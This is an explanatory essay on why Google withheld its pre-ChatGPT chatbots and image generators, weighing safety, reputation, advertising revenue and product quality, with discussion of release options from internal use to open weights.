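# Google's restraint before ChatGPT, and whether large AI developers should withhold capable models

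## What did Hinton mean by calling Google a "proper steward"?

On May 1, 2023, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google after ten years at the company. Hinton had worked since the 1970s on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all present-day artificial intelligence (AI). He told the newspaper that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, but said that until the previous year Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, careful not to release something that might cause harm. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, which threatened Google's core business, and Google began racing to deploy the same kind of product.

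Google had built several chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had kept them from the public. Every large AI developer now faces the same choice of whether to offer a capable system to everyone, to a few people, or to nobody outside the company. Hinton's phrase is one explanation of Google's choice. The US Department of Justice gave a less flattering one in its antitrust case over Google's search business. It argued that Google hesitated until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI became public, and then had an internal "code red", as Fortune (2023) reported.

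The Times article quotes only the words "proper steward" from Hinton's remark. The reporter paraphrased the rest, including the time limit on the praise. Prakash (2023) soon dropped that limit, writing in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Google "has been" a proper steward. Hinton wrote on Twitter the same day that he had not left in order to criticize the company. He added, as CNN reported, "Google has acted very responsibly," also without a time limit. Google had already opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public by then, so his tweet does not quite fit with the time-limited praise in the Times.

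An interview from the same week partly reconciles them. Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that Google had behaved responsibly by not releasing its chatbots, and added, "But you can only do that when you're the leader." He said Google had no choice once Microsoft had OpenAI's technology. On this view, restraint was responsible while Google led the field, and racing was excusable afterwards. That is rather modest praise, since a company could earn it without showing any restraint once restraint hurts its business.

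Hinton also had ties to Google, which had paid $44 million for the small company he founded with two students. He told Lazarus that he left partly to say good things about Google, which would be more credible from outside. He also said that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves. None of this makes him wrong, but it is a reason to check each part of his remark.

### Four claims in one remark

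The remark combines four claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Google had capable systems before its competitors released theirs.
- It held those systems back.
- It did so to prevent harm.
- Holding them back was right.

Hinton is a good witness to what Google had. In a June 2025 podcast interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, he said that Google had "very similar things" a year before ChatGPT and that he had seen them. The best known were the chatbots Meena and LaMDA. He also described PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, an ability he had long treated as a landmark of real understanding.

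His account of why the company held back is weaker evidence. In that same podcast he repeated that Google had behaved very responsibly, but said it had held back its chatbots "possibly because they were worried about their reputation". OpenAI, he said, had no reputation to lose and so could take the risk. He gave Business Insider much the same explanation in December 2025. A company worried about its reputation will often make the same decision as one worried about harm, because a chatbot that insults its users embarrasses its maker. The decisions can differ when the damage is hard to trace, as with spam or propaganda that nobody can link to a particular model. The word "possibly" also suggests that Hinton was inferring the motive and had not heard it from the people who made the decision.

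Google's motives don't settle whether it was right to hold back. That also depends on which harm is being considered. In 2023 one of Hinton's main concerns, according to Prakash, was that easy access to text and image generators would fill the world with fake content until the average person could no longer tell what was true. Keeping a chatbot inside the company clearly helps with that. Hinton also fears that people will build systems more intelligent than themselves and lose control of them. Withholding a model does much less about this, since the developer continues to build and run the system internally.

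### What there was to hold back

Whether Google "held back" its systems depends on what such a system is. In *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, Metz (2023) defines a neural network as a mathematical system that learns skills by analyzing data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, describes the network as layers of simple processing units, or "neurons", whose connections each have a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and over a very large number of adjustments the network becomes good at its task. Programmers write the procedure by which the network learns, but the finished system is "not something that anybody programmed", as Hinton said in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded when he received the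 physics prize in December 2024.

A large language model is a very large network of this kind. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, mainly by having it predict what comes next. They then turn it into a chatbot with further training and a simple interface.

At the end of training, the developer has a file of weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the larger models that anyone may download. Its weights take up 405 gigabytes of memory in a compact format, so running it requires at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which alone cost about $200,000 upfront. That is a large expense for a university laboratory but a small one for a company that has just trained such a model and already owns the machines.

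So the company can use a model for its own work on the day training ends, without a launch or an announcement. This is called internal deployment, whether or not the company later releases the model to the public. A company may also use a model inside an existing product, as Google does in its search engine. The public then benefits from the model's output without dealing with the model directly. "Held back" can therefore describe anything from a model nobody uses to one that half the company relies on.

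### From internal use to open weights

Between keeping the file and publishing it, developers have several options:

| Option | Who can use the model | Example | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer's own staff | Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, when first announced | Yes |
| Trusted testers | Outsiders whom the company selects | Google's Bard in February 2023 | Yes |
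| Restricted access | Approved users, for approved purposes | OpenAI's GPT-3 at its first release | Yes, by closing accounts |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up or pays | ChatGPT | Largely |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Llama 3.1 405B | No |

The idea of a range, rather than a choice between "open" and "closed", owes much to Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, staged release, access through a website that the developer hosts, access through a programming interface (which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code come with the weights. Unlike the other five, staged release is a way of moving along the range. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a predecessor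 of ChatGPT's models, publishing it in four sizes over nine months.

Both ends of her gradient carry risks. The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study it, but the harder it is to control what people do with it. A closed system leaves power with the few companies rich enough to build one.

Solaiman also placed the prominent generative systems of 2018 to 2022 on the gradient according to how their developers first released them. Google and DeepMind appeared most often at the closed end, while OpenAI restricted access without closing it off more often than any other company. This is independent support for Hinton's claim that Google held its systems back, but it doesn't show why the company did so. Solaiman wrote that powerful models may stay closed because they need more safeguards, but also that developers keep parts of their systems private for reasons of competition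 and intellectual property. Outsiders had little way to tell which reason applied, because only the developer can study a fully closed system, and it may show the public a flattering selection of results. Solaiman's example is an image generator whose published samples contained animals and human silhouettes but no recognisable people.

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, approached the same problem by considering how developers can control their models. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) pointed out that a trained model is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, an arrangement Shevlane called structured access. It requires controls on use (who may use the model, and for what) and on modification and copying, because a user who can retrain the model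 can also remove the limits on its use. Both kinds of control are far easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers.

Shevlane's best example is a failed attempt at selective disclosure. Researchers at Microsoft built a chatbot called DialoGPT and worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could get nothing out of it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane thinks no amount of selective disclosure solves this, because a user who knows enough to do useful things with a model also knows enough to do harmful things.

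Both ideas remain in use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) starts from them but objects that they leave the decision to the developer, and proposes that regulators administer the levels of access instead. Shevlane had already suggested something similar, writing that governments could regulate access decisions. Hinton's word "steward" implies the older arrangement, in which the company decides and everyone else has to rely on its judgment.

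### Which steps a developer can take back

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can close an account, add a filter, or remove an ability that turns out to be dangerous. It cannot take back what users have already produced or what competitors have seen. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after it had posted racist messages. That stopped the messages, but people still bring up Tay, and according to Hinton, the episode was what made Google cautious.

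Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards by further training, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. Developers therefore have to take any precautions before publication, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes that stage. In the Nobel interview, Hinton called releasing large models' weights "crazy" because a malicious user can then adapt a large model instead of having to train one. Developers also cannot always control when the weights become public. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterward, but someone leaked them twelve days later.

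However, an irreversible release may still reach few people at first. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access. A model may be free to download but unusable for anyone without the hardware to run it, whereas a well-designed chat window lets people with no technical skill use a model they could never run themselves. A hosted chatbot may therefore reach more people in its first month than a downloadable model.

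Before November 2022, Google declined to release a chatbot hosted on its own servers, a step it could largely have reversed. The argument that a release can't be undone, which applies well to open weights, therefore only partly supports Google's decision. A defence of that decision has to point to harm that would have happened before Google could react, or to effects that would outlast a withdrawal, such as a race among competitors.

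### Papers, models and training runs

Withholding a model is different from withholding research. Shevlane observed that debate about caution in AI had mostly been about which papers, code and models researchers should publish. Google shared its research freely, and in 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the network design now used in most leading models, including OpenAI's. Solaiman notes that technical papers make a system easier to replicate. A company that publishes its methods but withholds its models therefore mostly delays others rather than stopping them, for a time that depends largely on their money and skill.

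Withholding a model is also different from not building it. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A laboratory could have broken this moratorium without releasing any model. Hinton did not sign the letter, though he told the Times that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". He told Lazarus that a pause had no chance, because China would carry on if the West stopped.

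Hinton's praise for Google covers only its decisions about releasing models. The company kept training larger models during the years when he considered it a proper steward, and one of them, PaLM, persuaded him that machines might replace people.

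## What had Google built, and how was it kept inside?

Google described two chatbots in research papers before ChatGPT appeared, Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in January 2022. Both came out of a project that Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, had started on the side around 2018. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, joined later. Readers can use the papers to check Hinton's claim that Google had similar systems first.

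### Meena

Most earlier chatbots that could talk about anything relied on hand-written rules, stored replies or other hand-built components. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a single neural network could replace these if they just made it larger and trained it on more data. Their chatbot, Meena, had 2.6 billion weights (also called parameters) and was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. It learned to predict each message from up to seven earlier turns of the same conversation. To answer a user, Meena generated 20 candidate replies and picked the one it rated most probable.

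The researchers paid crowd workers to judge whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. They added the second question because a chatbot can do well on the first by giving dull replies. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, but was never specific. Meena's final score, the average of the two percentages, was 79%. People scored 86%, and the best of four rival chatbots scored 56%.

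The team also compared several versions of Meena and found that the better a version predicted the next word, the higher people rated its conversation. Prediction accuracy accounted for 93% of the variation in the ratings. This suggested that Google could build a better chatbot largely by using more data and computing power to train a better predictor, and the project took that approach.

In about a third of test conversations, the basic version of Meena began to repeat itself towards the end. When one user accused it of lying, it kept replying that it would love to go to Japan. The researchers fixed most of the repetition with a rule that blocked repeated phrases, and they added a filter for toxic replies. But they never encouraged their testers to provoke Meena, so its score of 79% is weak evidence of how it would have behaved with hostile users.

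### LaMDA

LaMDA was about 50 times larger than Meena. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) reported in *LaMDA* that the biggest version had 137 billion weights and learned from 1.56 trillion words. Half of the training data was dialogue from public forums, and the rest came from web pages, Wikipedia and documents about programming. Training took slightly more computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

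Increasing LaMDA's size made it more fluent but hardly any safer. Before tuning, the smallest version, with 2 billion weights, scored 84.8% on safety, and the largest scored 88%. The researchers expected this, since a model trained to imitate text will imitate the unsafe parts too. They therefore tuned LaMDA using human judgments.

To make LaMDA safer, Google's researchers first wrote a list of rules based on the company's 2018 AI Principles. The rules barred LaMDA from giving medical or financial advice, using slurs, spreading conspiracy theories or explaining how to do harm, among many other things. Crowd workers then held 8,000 conversations with the model, some of them meant to make it break the rules, and other workers labeled the replies that did. The researchers used these labels to train LaMDA to predict whether a reply was unsafe. In use, it generated several candidate replies, discarded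 those it rated too risky and ranked the rest by quality.

To tune LaMDA for factual grounding, Google had crowd workers look up the claims in its replies and rewrite the replies to fit what they found. The model learned to copy this procedure, with access to a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA drafted a reply that she had inspired the painter Miró. This was almost impossible, since Miró had been active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibition in the 1970s. LaMDA sent two queries to the search system, found no support for the claim, and replied instead that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

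The scores for the largest model before and after all the tuning were as follows:

| Measure | What the raters judged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Whether the reply made sense in context | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific | Whether it fitted this context and not just any | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | Whether it would catch attention or arouse curiosity | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safe | Whether it kept to all the safety rules | 88.0% | 95.2% |
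| Grounded | Of replies with factual claims, the share that a known source supported | 57.9% | 73.2% |
| Informative | Of all replies, the share with supported factual claims | 41.3% | 62.3% |

Tuning cut unsafe replies from 12% to just under 5%. The test used conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model, so the rate in ordinary use was probably lower. But a crude joke and an incitement to violence counted equally as failures in the score. Thoppilan and colleagues conceded that most of their testers found common problems but not rare ones, and everyone who held these conversations was in the United States.

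The grounding score measures whether a source supports a claim, which isn't quite the same as whether the claim is true. The share of all replies that contained supported facts also rose, so the score didn't rise simply because the model made fewer factual claims. Even after tuning, more than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies had no support, which is a poor rate for a company whose main product answers questions.

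### What LaMDA lacked

ChatGPT differed from LaMDA mainly in what its developer had trained it to do. OpenAI used people's rankings of whole answers to teach its model to follow instructions, so a user could ask for an essay, a summary or code. Google's raters mostly scored LaMDA as a conversation partner. Thoppilan and colleagues measured its helpfulness only in two small trials. In one, LaMDA recommended music, and raters found 57% of its messages helpful. In the other, it pretended to be Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain, and raters found 65% of its messages helpful.

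LaMDA's other skills were uneven. In the published samples, it wrote a correct Python function for reversing text, but when the user asked for the same thing in C++, it left out the function that was supposed to do the reversing. It also told a user who had given away 18,371 of 184,624 apples that six were left. ChatGPT made similar mistakes, and when it launched it lacked LaMDA's ability to look things up and link to its sources.

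Hinton's claim is therefore fair for the underlying model, but less so for the product. Thoppilan and colleagues called LaMDA a recipe from which Google could eventually make versions for particular uses. Google caused part of the gap between model and product by limiting who could use LaMDA, since developers improve a chatbot by watching people use it. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, or one of his colleagues made this point on stage in May 2022: "we need people to experience the technology and provide feedback" (*Google Demos New Conversational AI Model and Opens AI Test Kitchen*, 2022).

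### The proposals to let them out

Google announced Meena and its decision not to release it on the same day, January 28, 2020. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was not offering outsiders a research demo for the time being because of safety and bias challenges. They added that Google was considering whether to publish the model's weights and might do so within months, but it never did.

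Most of the evidence about what happened next comes from Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 report. It relies on unnamed insiders and two named former employees: Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, and Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later dismissed. De Freitas and Shazeer declined to be interviewed.

According to Nemade, the team wanted to release Meena at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 the year before. Google's leadership refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness. Between about 2020 and the end of 2021 (Fox Business gives no exact dates), De Freitas and Shazeer also asked Google to give outside researchers access and later to put up a public demo, but executives turned down both requests. A Google spokesman did not dispute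 the general picture. He said the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years".

From 2020, the two engineers also looked for ways to build their chatbot into Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used every month on phones and home speakers. This proposal got further than the others. The Assistant team ran experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, but executives stopped short of a public demo.

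The public first heard of LaMDA in May 2021, when Pichai presented it at I/O, Google's annual developer conference. He showed two recorded conversations rather than a live demonstration. In them, LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Researchers had prepared the conversations only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. VentureBeat's *Google demos LaMDA a next generation AI for dialogue* quotes him saying that LaMDA was still in research and development but that Google was already using it internally "to explore novel interactions".

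By then De Freitas and Shazeer were losing patience. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters.

Google reportedly also considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its I/O conference in May 2022. Lemoine, who believed the chatbot was sentient, told Fox Business that the company dropped the plan after his conclusions caused controversy among staff. This is the weakest item in the record because it rests on Lemoine's account of the effect of his own actions, which he gave after Google had dismissed him.

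At that conference Google instead announced LaMDA 2, an improved version of LaMDA, and AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying it. Thousands of Google employees had already tested LaMDA. The app was also internal at first, though Pichai said Google might later admit AI researchers, social scientists and human rights experts, as BigDATAwire reported. On August 25, 2022, Google began opening the app to small groups of people in the United States who had asked for access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).

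These users got three narrow tasks, which Google (2022) described on its New Zealand blog. In the first, they named a place and LaMDA offered ways to explore it in their imagination. In the second, they gave LaMDA a goal, which it broke into smaller tasks. For someone who wanted to start a garden, it suggested steps such as picking a style and getting rid of pests, according to *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022). The third was an open-ended conversation only about dogs, which Google presented as a test of whether LaMDA could stay on the subject when a user tried to change it.

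Some members of the public could talk to a Google chatbot three months before ChatGPT was released. However, they had to apply, and they could not ask it whatever they liked, the freedom that made ChatGPT popular. In the terms used above, Google had moved from internal use to restricted access.

### Image generators

Google treated its image generators similarly. In 2022 it described two systems that turn written descriptions into pictures, Imagen and Parti, but did not offer Imagen for public use. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives the reasons. Imagen had learned from huge collections of pictures and text that nobody had checked closely. In small internal tests, it tended to give people lighter skin and to match occupations to Western gender stereotypes. People could also have used it to make fake photographs of real people.

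At first Google stopped even its own employees from generating pictures of people with Imagen. They complained that other companies' systems allowed it. The researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces to check whether an existing filter could recognise photorealistic ones. It could, so Google let staff generate people as long as no face looked like a photograph. This reduced the danger of fake photographs but did nothing about stereotypes, and Google kept Imagen internal.

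The case shows what internal testing can achieve. The team found a problem, built a safeguard, measured it and relaxed the rule, all without involving the public. However, it had only its own staff to tell it what users would want.

### How Google reviewed its own systems

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify potential drone targets. The principles set seven aims, including that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias and be "built and tested for safety". They also listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

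Such general language does not decide whether to release a chatbot. Google therefore set up a review process, which Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* outlines in four steps:

- **Intake.** Any team can ask for advice, and the reviewers also look at forthcoming research papers and product ideas. They identify which principles apply.
- **Analysis.** The reviewers weigh the scale of the possible benefits and harms, and consult specialists in privacy, security and fairness. They also look at how Google decided similar cases, much as a court would.
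- **Adjustment.** They recommend tests and changes, and sometimes bring in outside advisers.
- **Decision.** They decide whether Google should pursue the project. If the decision could affect several products, it goes to a council of senior executives. The outcome can become a precedent.

The best-documented case is facial recognition. In 2018, reviewers at Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, considered a general-purpose facial recognition service. Customers could have built it into almost any product, including a surveillance system. The reviewers proposed withholding it until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. Because the decision would set a precedent, it went to the executive council, which agreed and told the team to focus on narrow uses.

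The team spent several years on one such use, a service that recognises celebrities. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), it consulted people inside and outside the company, obtained the council's approval and then released a tightly restricted version. Google gave up possible sales, so the process clearly could stop a product it might have sold. The release also looks a lot like AI Test Kitchen, since in both cases Google held back the general system and offered a narrow one to fewer people, but there is no record that the first decision served as a precedent for the second.

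In 2019 a Google Cloud committee also rejected a product for judging people's creditworthiness because it could have disadvantaged women and minorities, and in 2020 it confirmed the decision. A second committee turned down many customers' requests for custom systems of this kind, and Google eventually paused all such work.

The executive council considered large language models in 2021 and decided that research could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch any such model without a full review. LaMDA had gone through eleven reviews by the time of the 2022 update. Google listed the main concerns as fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in machines.

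### How often the answer was no

Google has published only rough figures on its reviews. Six months after introducing the principles, it reported more than 100 reviews. Most projects had fitted the principles, reviewers had changed some, and Google had held off on "a small number" of product uses, such as facial recognition. In 2022 the central team alone carried out hundreds of reviews, and most approved the project on condition that the product team followed the reviewers' suggestions.

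A high approval rate doesn't prove the process was weak, because teams that expect a refusal may never apply, and many of the reviews concerned datasets or minor features. But outsiders can't tell whether the process was careful or lenient without knowing how many requests it refused and why. The refusals Google describes also reflect well on it. Its progress reports discuss facial recognition and credit scoring at length, whereas the account of Meena's rejection comes from a former employee.

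The principles also gave reviewers wide discretion. Reviewers had to judge whether the likely benefits "substantially" exceeded the foreseeable risks, and by 2022 Google was telling them to consider the harm of not launching a product as well. A reasonable person could have used this test to justify either releasing LaMDA or withholding it. In hard cases, the council of senior product, research and business executives made the final decision. They knew the technology and had the authority to stop a launch, but they also had a direct interest in how Google's products performed.

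### Outside advice and internal dissent

Google did try to bring in independent advisers. In its 2018 update it had promised an external advisory group, and in March 2019 it named the members of an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Thousands of employees and outside supporters soon signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. The company said the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. It kept consulting outside experts on particular projects, but it chose when to ask them and could ignore their advice.

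The next dispute was over research on the technology behind LaMDA. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, had written a paper with colleagues on the risks of large language models. In late 2020 she said Google had fired her for refusing to retract it and for complaining about the matter in an email to colleagues. Google said it had accepted her resignation rather than fired her, and that the research was not rigorous enough.

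These accounts conflict, and the public record does not fully settle which is right. Google wrote in its 2021 update, without naming Gebru, that after "a prominent researcher left" it had made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent, and had appointed specialists to look at sensitive departures. It also promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. A little over a year after the dispute, Google's chatbot researchers, Thoppilan and colleagues, cited the disputed paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, among earlier work on bias in language models.

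Lemoine's case was different, since few experts agreed with him. In 2022 he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient. Google dismissed him, saying that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its employment and data security rules by publishing the material. Publishing confidential conversations is an ordinary reason for dismissal, and nothing in LaMDA's design or test results supported his conclusion. Yet Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a machine and still came to believe it was sentient, which bore out one of the reviewers' concerns. Months earlier, Thoppilan and colleagues had warned that people treat humanlike systems as human even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

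Critics inside Google could point out problems, and in Gebru's case the company adjusted its procedures, but none of them could make it release a system, withhold one or explain a decision. Until August 2022, people outside the company could read about LaMDA's safety scores but couldn't test the chatbot.

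## Was it caution, reputation or the search business?

Google's executives, its former employees and the US government have between them offered four explanations for why the company did not release its chatbots to the public. It may have worried about harm to users and society, or about damage to its reputation. It may have been protecting the advertising that pays for its search engine. Or the chatbots may not have been good enough.

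A chatbot that invents facts is harmful, embarrassing and a poor product all at once, so most of the evidence fits several of these explanations. They differ more clearly in what should have ended the wait:

| Explanation | What held the chatbots back | What should have led Google to release one |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for users and society | Likely harm, whether or not anyone blamed Google for it | Evidence that the harm had become small |
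| Reputation | Offensive or false replies under Google's name | A competitor that took the criticism first |
| Search advertising | Fewer searches and fewer clicks on advertisements | A competitor that threatened to take those searches anyway |
| Product quality | Replies too unreliable to be useful | A better chatbot |

### What Google stood to lose

An unreliable chatbot was a greater risk for Google than for a start-up with few customers. People come to Google for correct information, and many would have taken a chatbot's reply as Google's own answer. Fortune (2023) reported that at a staff meeting in March 2023, an employee asked why search should be the first big use of a technology that was poor at sticking to facts. Krawczyk, who answered for the Bard team, said that Bard was not search, but admitted that Google could not stop people from using it that way.

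Investors also punished Google for an error that few people would have noticed from a start-up. In February 2023 Bard publicly gave a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value, according to Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*. ChatGPT had been making similar mistakes for two months while its popularity grew. Part of Alphabet's loss was probably a reaction to Microsoft's challenge rather than to the error.

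Chatbots also fit badly with how Google makes money. Companies pay Google when people click on the advertisements next to search results, and search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question fully gives the user less reason to click. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, a December 2022 commentary, added that advertisements are awkward in a conversation because the user gets an answer and then a pitch to go somewhere else. It quoted Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who argued that Google does not want to answer every question outright because people would have less need to click around the web and return to Google.

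Google was also concerned about website owners, who let it use their pages partly because it sends them visitors. A chatbot that condenses many pages into one paragraph sends fewer. According to Fox Business, Google executives said internally that the company had to introduce generative AI (systems that produce text or images) without upsetting these owners, for instance by linking to sources.

Chatbot answers also take more computing than search results. A search engine finds most of its results in an index it has already built, whereas a language model runs its network again for every word or part of a word it writes. Google already weighed such costs in ordinary search. Pandu Nayak, a senior search executive, testified that adding data improves results less and less while the cost of processing it rises, so Google stops at a "sweet spot".

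A simple comparison shows how these incentives work. Let *N* be the revenue a company expects from new users of its chatbot, *R* the expected damage to its reputation, *A* the advertising revenue it loses as people search less, and *C* the cost of computing. A release pays if

*N* > *R* + *A* + *C*.

For a start-up, *R* is small and *A* is zero, but for Google both were large. Google's *N* was small because most people who would have used its chatbot were already its customers. The comparison leaves out harm to the public unless the company's leaders care about it or expect someone to hold them accountable for it.

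The comparison changes once a competitor releases a chatbot. Google then loses some searches whether or not it follows, so *A* is no longer a reason to wait. *N* now includes the users it would otherwise lose. *R* falls too because, as TheWrap pointed out, ChatGPT would draw some of the criticism Google would otherwise have received, and people would learn from using it to distrust chatbots' answers. A company that cared only about profit would therefore have waited until late 2022 and then hurried. But leaders who cared about harm might have done the same if they thought a second chatbot would add little to the harm from the first.

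### Three explanations from Google's executives

About two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google employees asked their leaders whether the company had missed its chance. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which drew on a CNBC report of the meeting, Pichai and Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". They were worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Dean added that Google wanted to bring language models, so far used "under the covers", into more prominent products, but had to get this right.

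Pichai and Dean had a reason to present the delay as a choice, since otherwise they would have had to admit to their own staff that a much smaller company had beaten them. But executives trying to sound noble would probably not have cited reputational risk. This makes it more believable that reputation mattered, but other motives may have mattered too.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of search, gave a more flattering account on October 26, 2023, while testifying for Google in the government's antitrust case. Google's own lawyer asked him how generative AI was affecting search and advertising, according to the trial transcript published by The Capitol Forum (2023). Raghavan explained that Google had used transformers inside its search engine since 2018 to work out what people meant, such as recognizing that someone who types "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with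 pets" wants a vacuum cleaner. He said ChatGPT had put the same technology directly in front of users. Google had tested doing this but thought it "not quite yet responsible" because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity".

He used "factuality" to mean that the models got things wrong "more often than we would tolerate at Google", and "toxicity" to mean that they sometimes went on a rant. The LaMDA tests described above support both points, even for the tuned version. But his wording leaves the motive unclear, because the errors Google would not tolerate may be those that hurt people or those that people don't expect from Google.

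Raghavan had a great deal at stake because the government was accusing Google, and his own part of it, of slowing innovation to protect a monopoly. Citing responsibility was the best available answer. He was under oath, but a witness's account of a general "sense" inside a company is hard to disprove. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, also noted that his modest picture of the technology contradicted what Google told investors. That same week, Pichai had told investors how "excited and confident" Google was about AI.

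Google's actions in 2023 are better evidence than Raghavan's account of them. By the time he testified, Google was also putting AI-written summaries above some search results, but only for users in the United States, Japan and India who had opted in. When the judge asked which searches received a summary, Raghavan said Google held back on legal and medical questions, where it did not want to be "making up stuff", but did offer summaries to people shopping for strollers. This is roughly what we would expect if Google was acting out of concern for users. If its overriding aim had been to protect advertising, it would have had more reason to keep the summaries away from shoppers, whom advertisers pay to reach.

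Pichai returned to the question on April 7, 2026, in a podcast interview that PPC Land summarized. He called the usual story, in which Google invented the transformer but failed to use it, "a bit misunderstood". He said Google had built transformers to solve product problems such as translation and quickly used them to improve search. Google had even conceived the product that became ChatGPT, he said, in the form of LaMDA. But he said the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic", and that Google had "a higher bar, maybe" for the quality of what it released, after years of rigorously measuring its search results.

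By then Google had caught up with its competitors, and Pichai could describe the delay as the result of high standards. His remark about toxicity fits the untuned LaMDA better than the tuned one. As for the higher bar, the government had shown at the trial that Google's standards for search itself could slip. The average time before results appeared grew from 150 to 650 milliseconds between 2011 and 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024). Speed is only one part of quality, but Pichai himself emphasized it in the interview.

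The executives emphasized reputation when speaking to employees, responsibility when addressing the court, and quality on a podcast about technology and business. These explanations may all be true together. None of them includes advertising revenue, the motive that Google's lawyers would least have wanted an executive to discuss.

### Tay and the view from the chatbot team

Former employees were freer to talk about less flattering motives. Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's first product manager, told Kantrowitz in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that public relations worries and what had happened to Microsoft's Tay had held it back.

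In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the personality of a teenager. Users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler, and the company had to withdraw it almost at once. According to Fox Business, some Google employees brought up Tay when they worried about Meena. The comparison was reasonable in one way, since people would certainly have tried to provoke a Google chatbot too. But Tay mostly damaged Microsoft's image. A company that treats Tay as its main warning will probably prepare well for offensive replies, but may pay less attention to harm that gets little publicity.

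Nemade said public relations were "always top of mind" for Google's leaders, whereas OpenAI hardly cared about them and was willing to release a system and then improve it with its users. He was convinced that Google would have kept waiting if OpenAI had not forced it to act. He also said Google's leaders rejected Meena's release because it did not meet the AI Principles. Both explanations can be true, because leaders could have cited the principles as the official grounds for a decision they also wanted for other reasons.

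Nemade knew the project well, but he left in 2020 and could not have seen the later decisions from inside. As a product manager, he also had some reason to believe that timid bosses stopped a good product. In a January 2023 interview quoted by Fox Business, Noam Shazeer said that he and De Freitas would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". This fits the comparison of gains and losses above, in which the same chatbot is a bigger risk for Google than for a new company. But Shazeer was by then running such a company, which gave him a more direct interest than Nemade had, and his remark doesn't show which risk Google's leaders had in mind.

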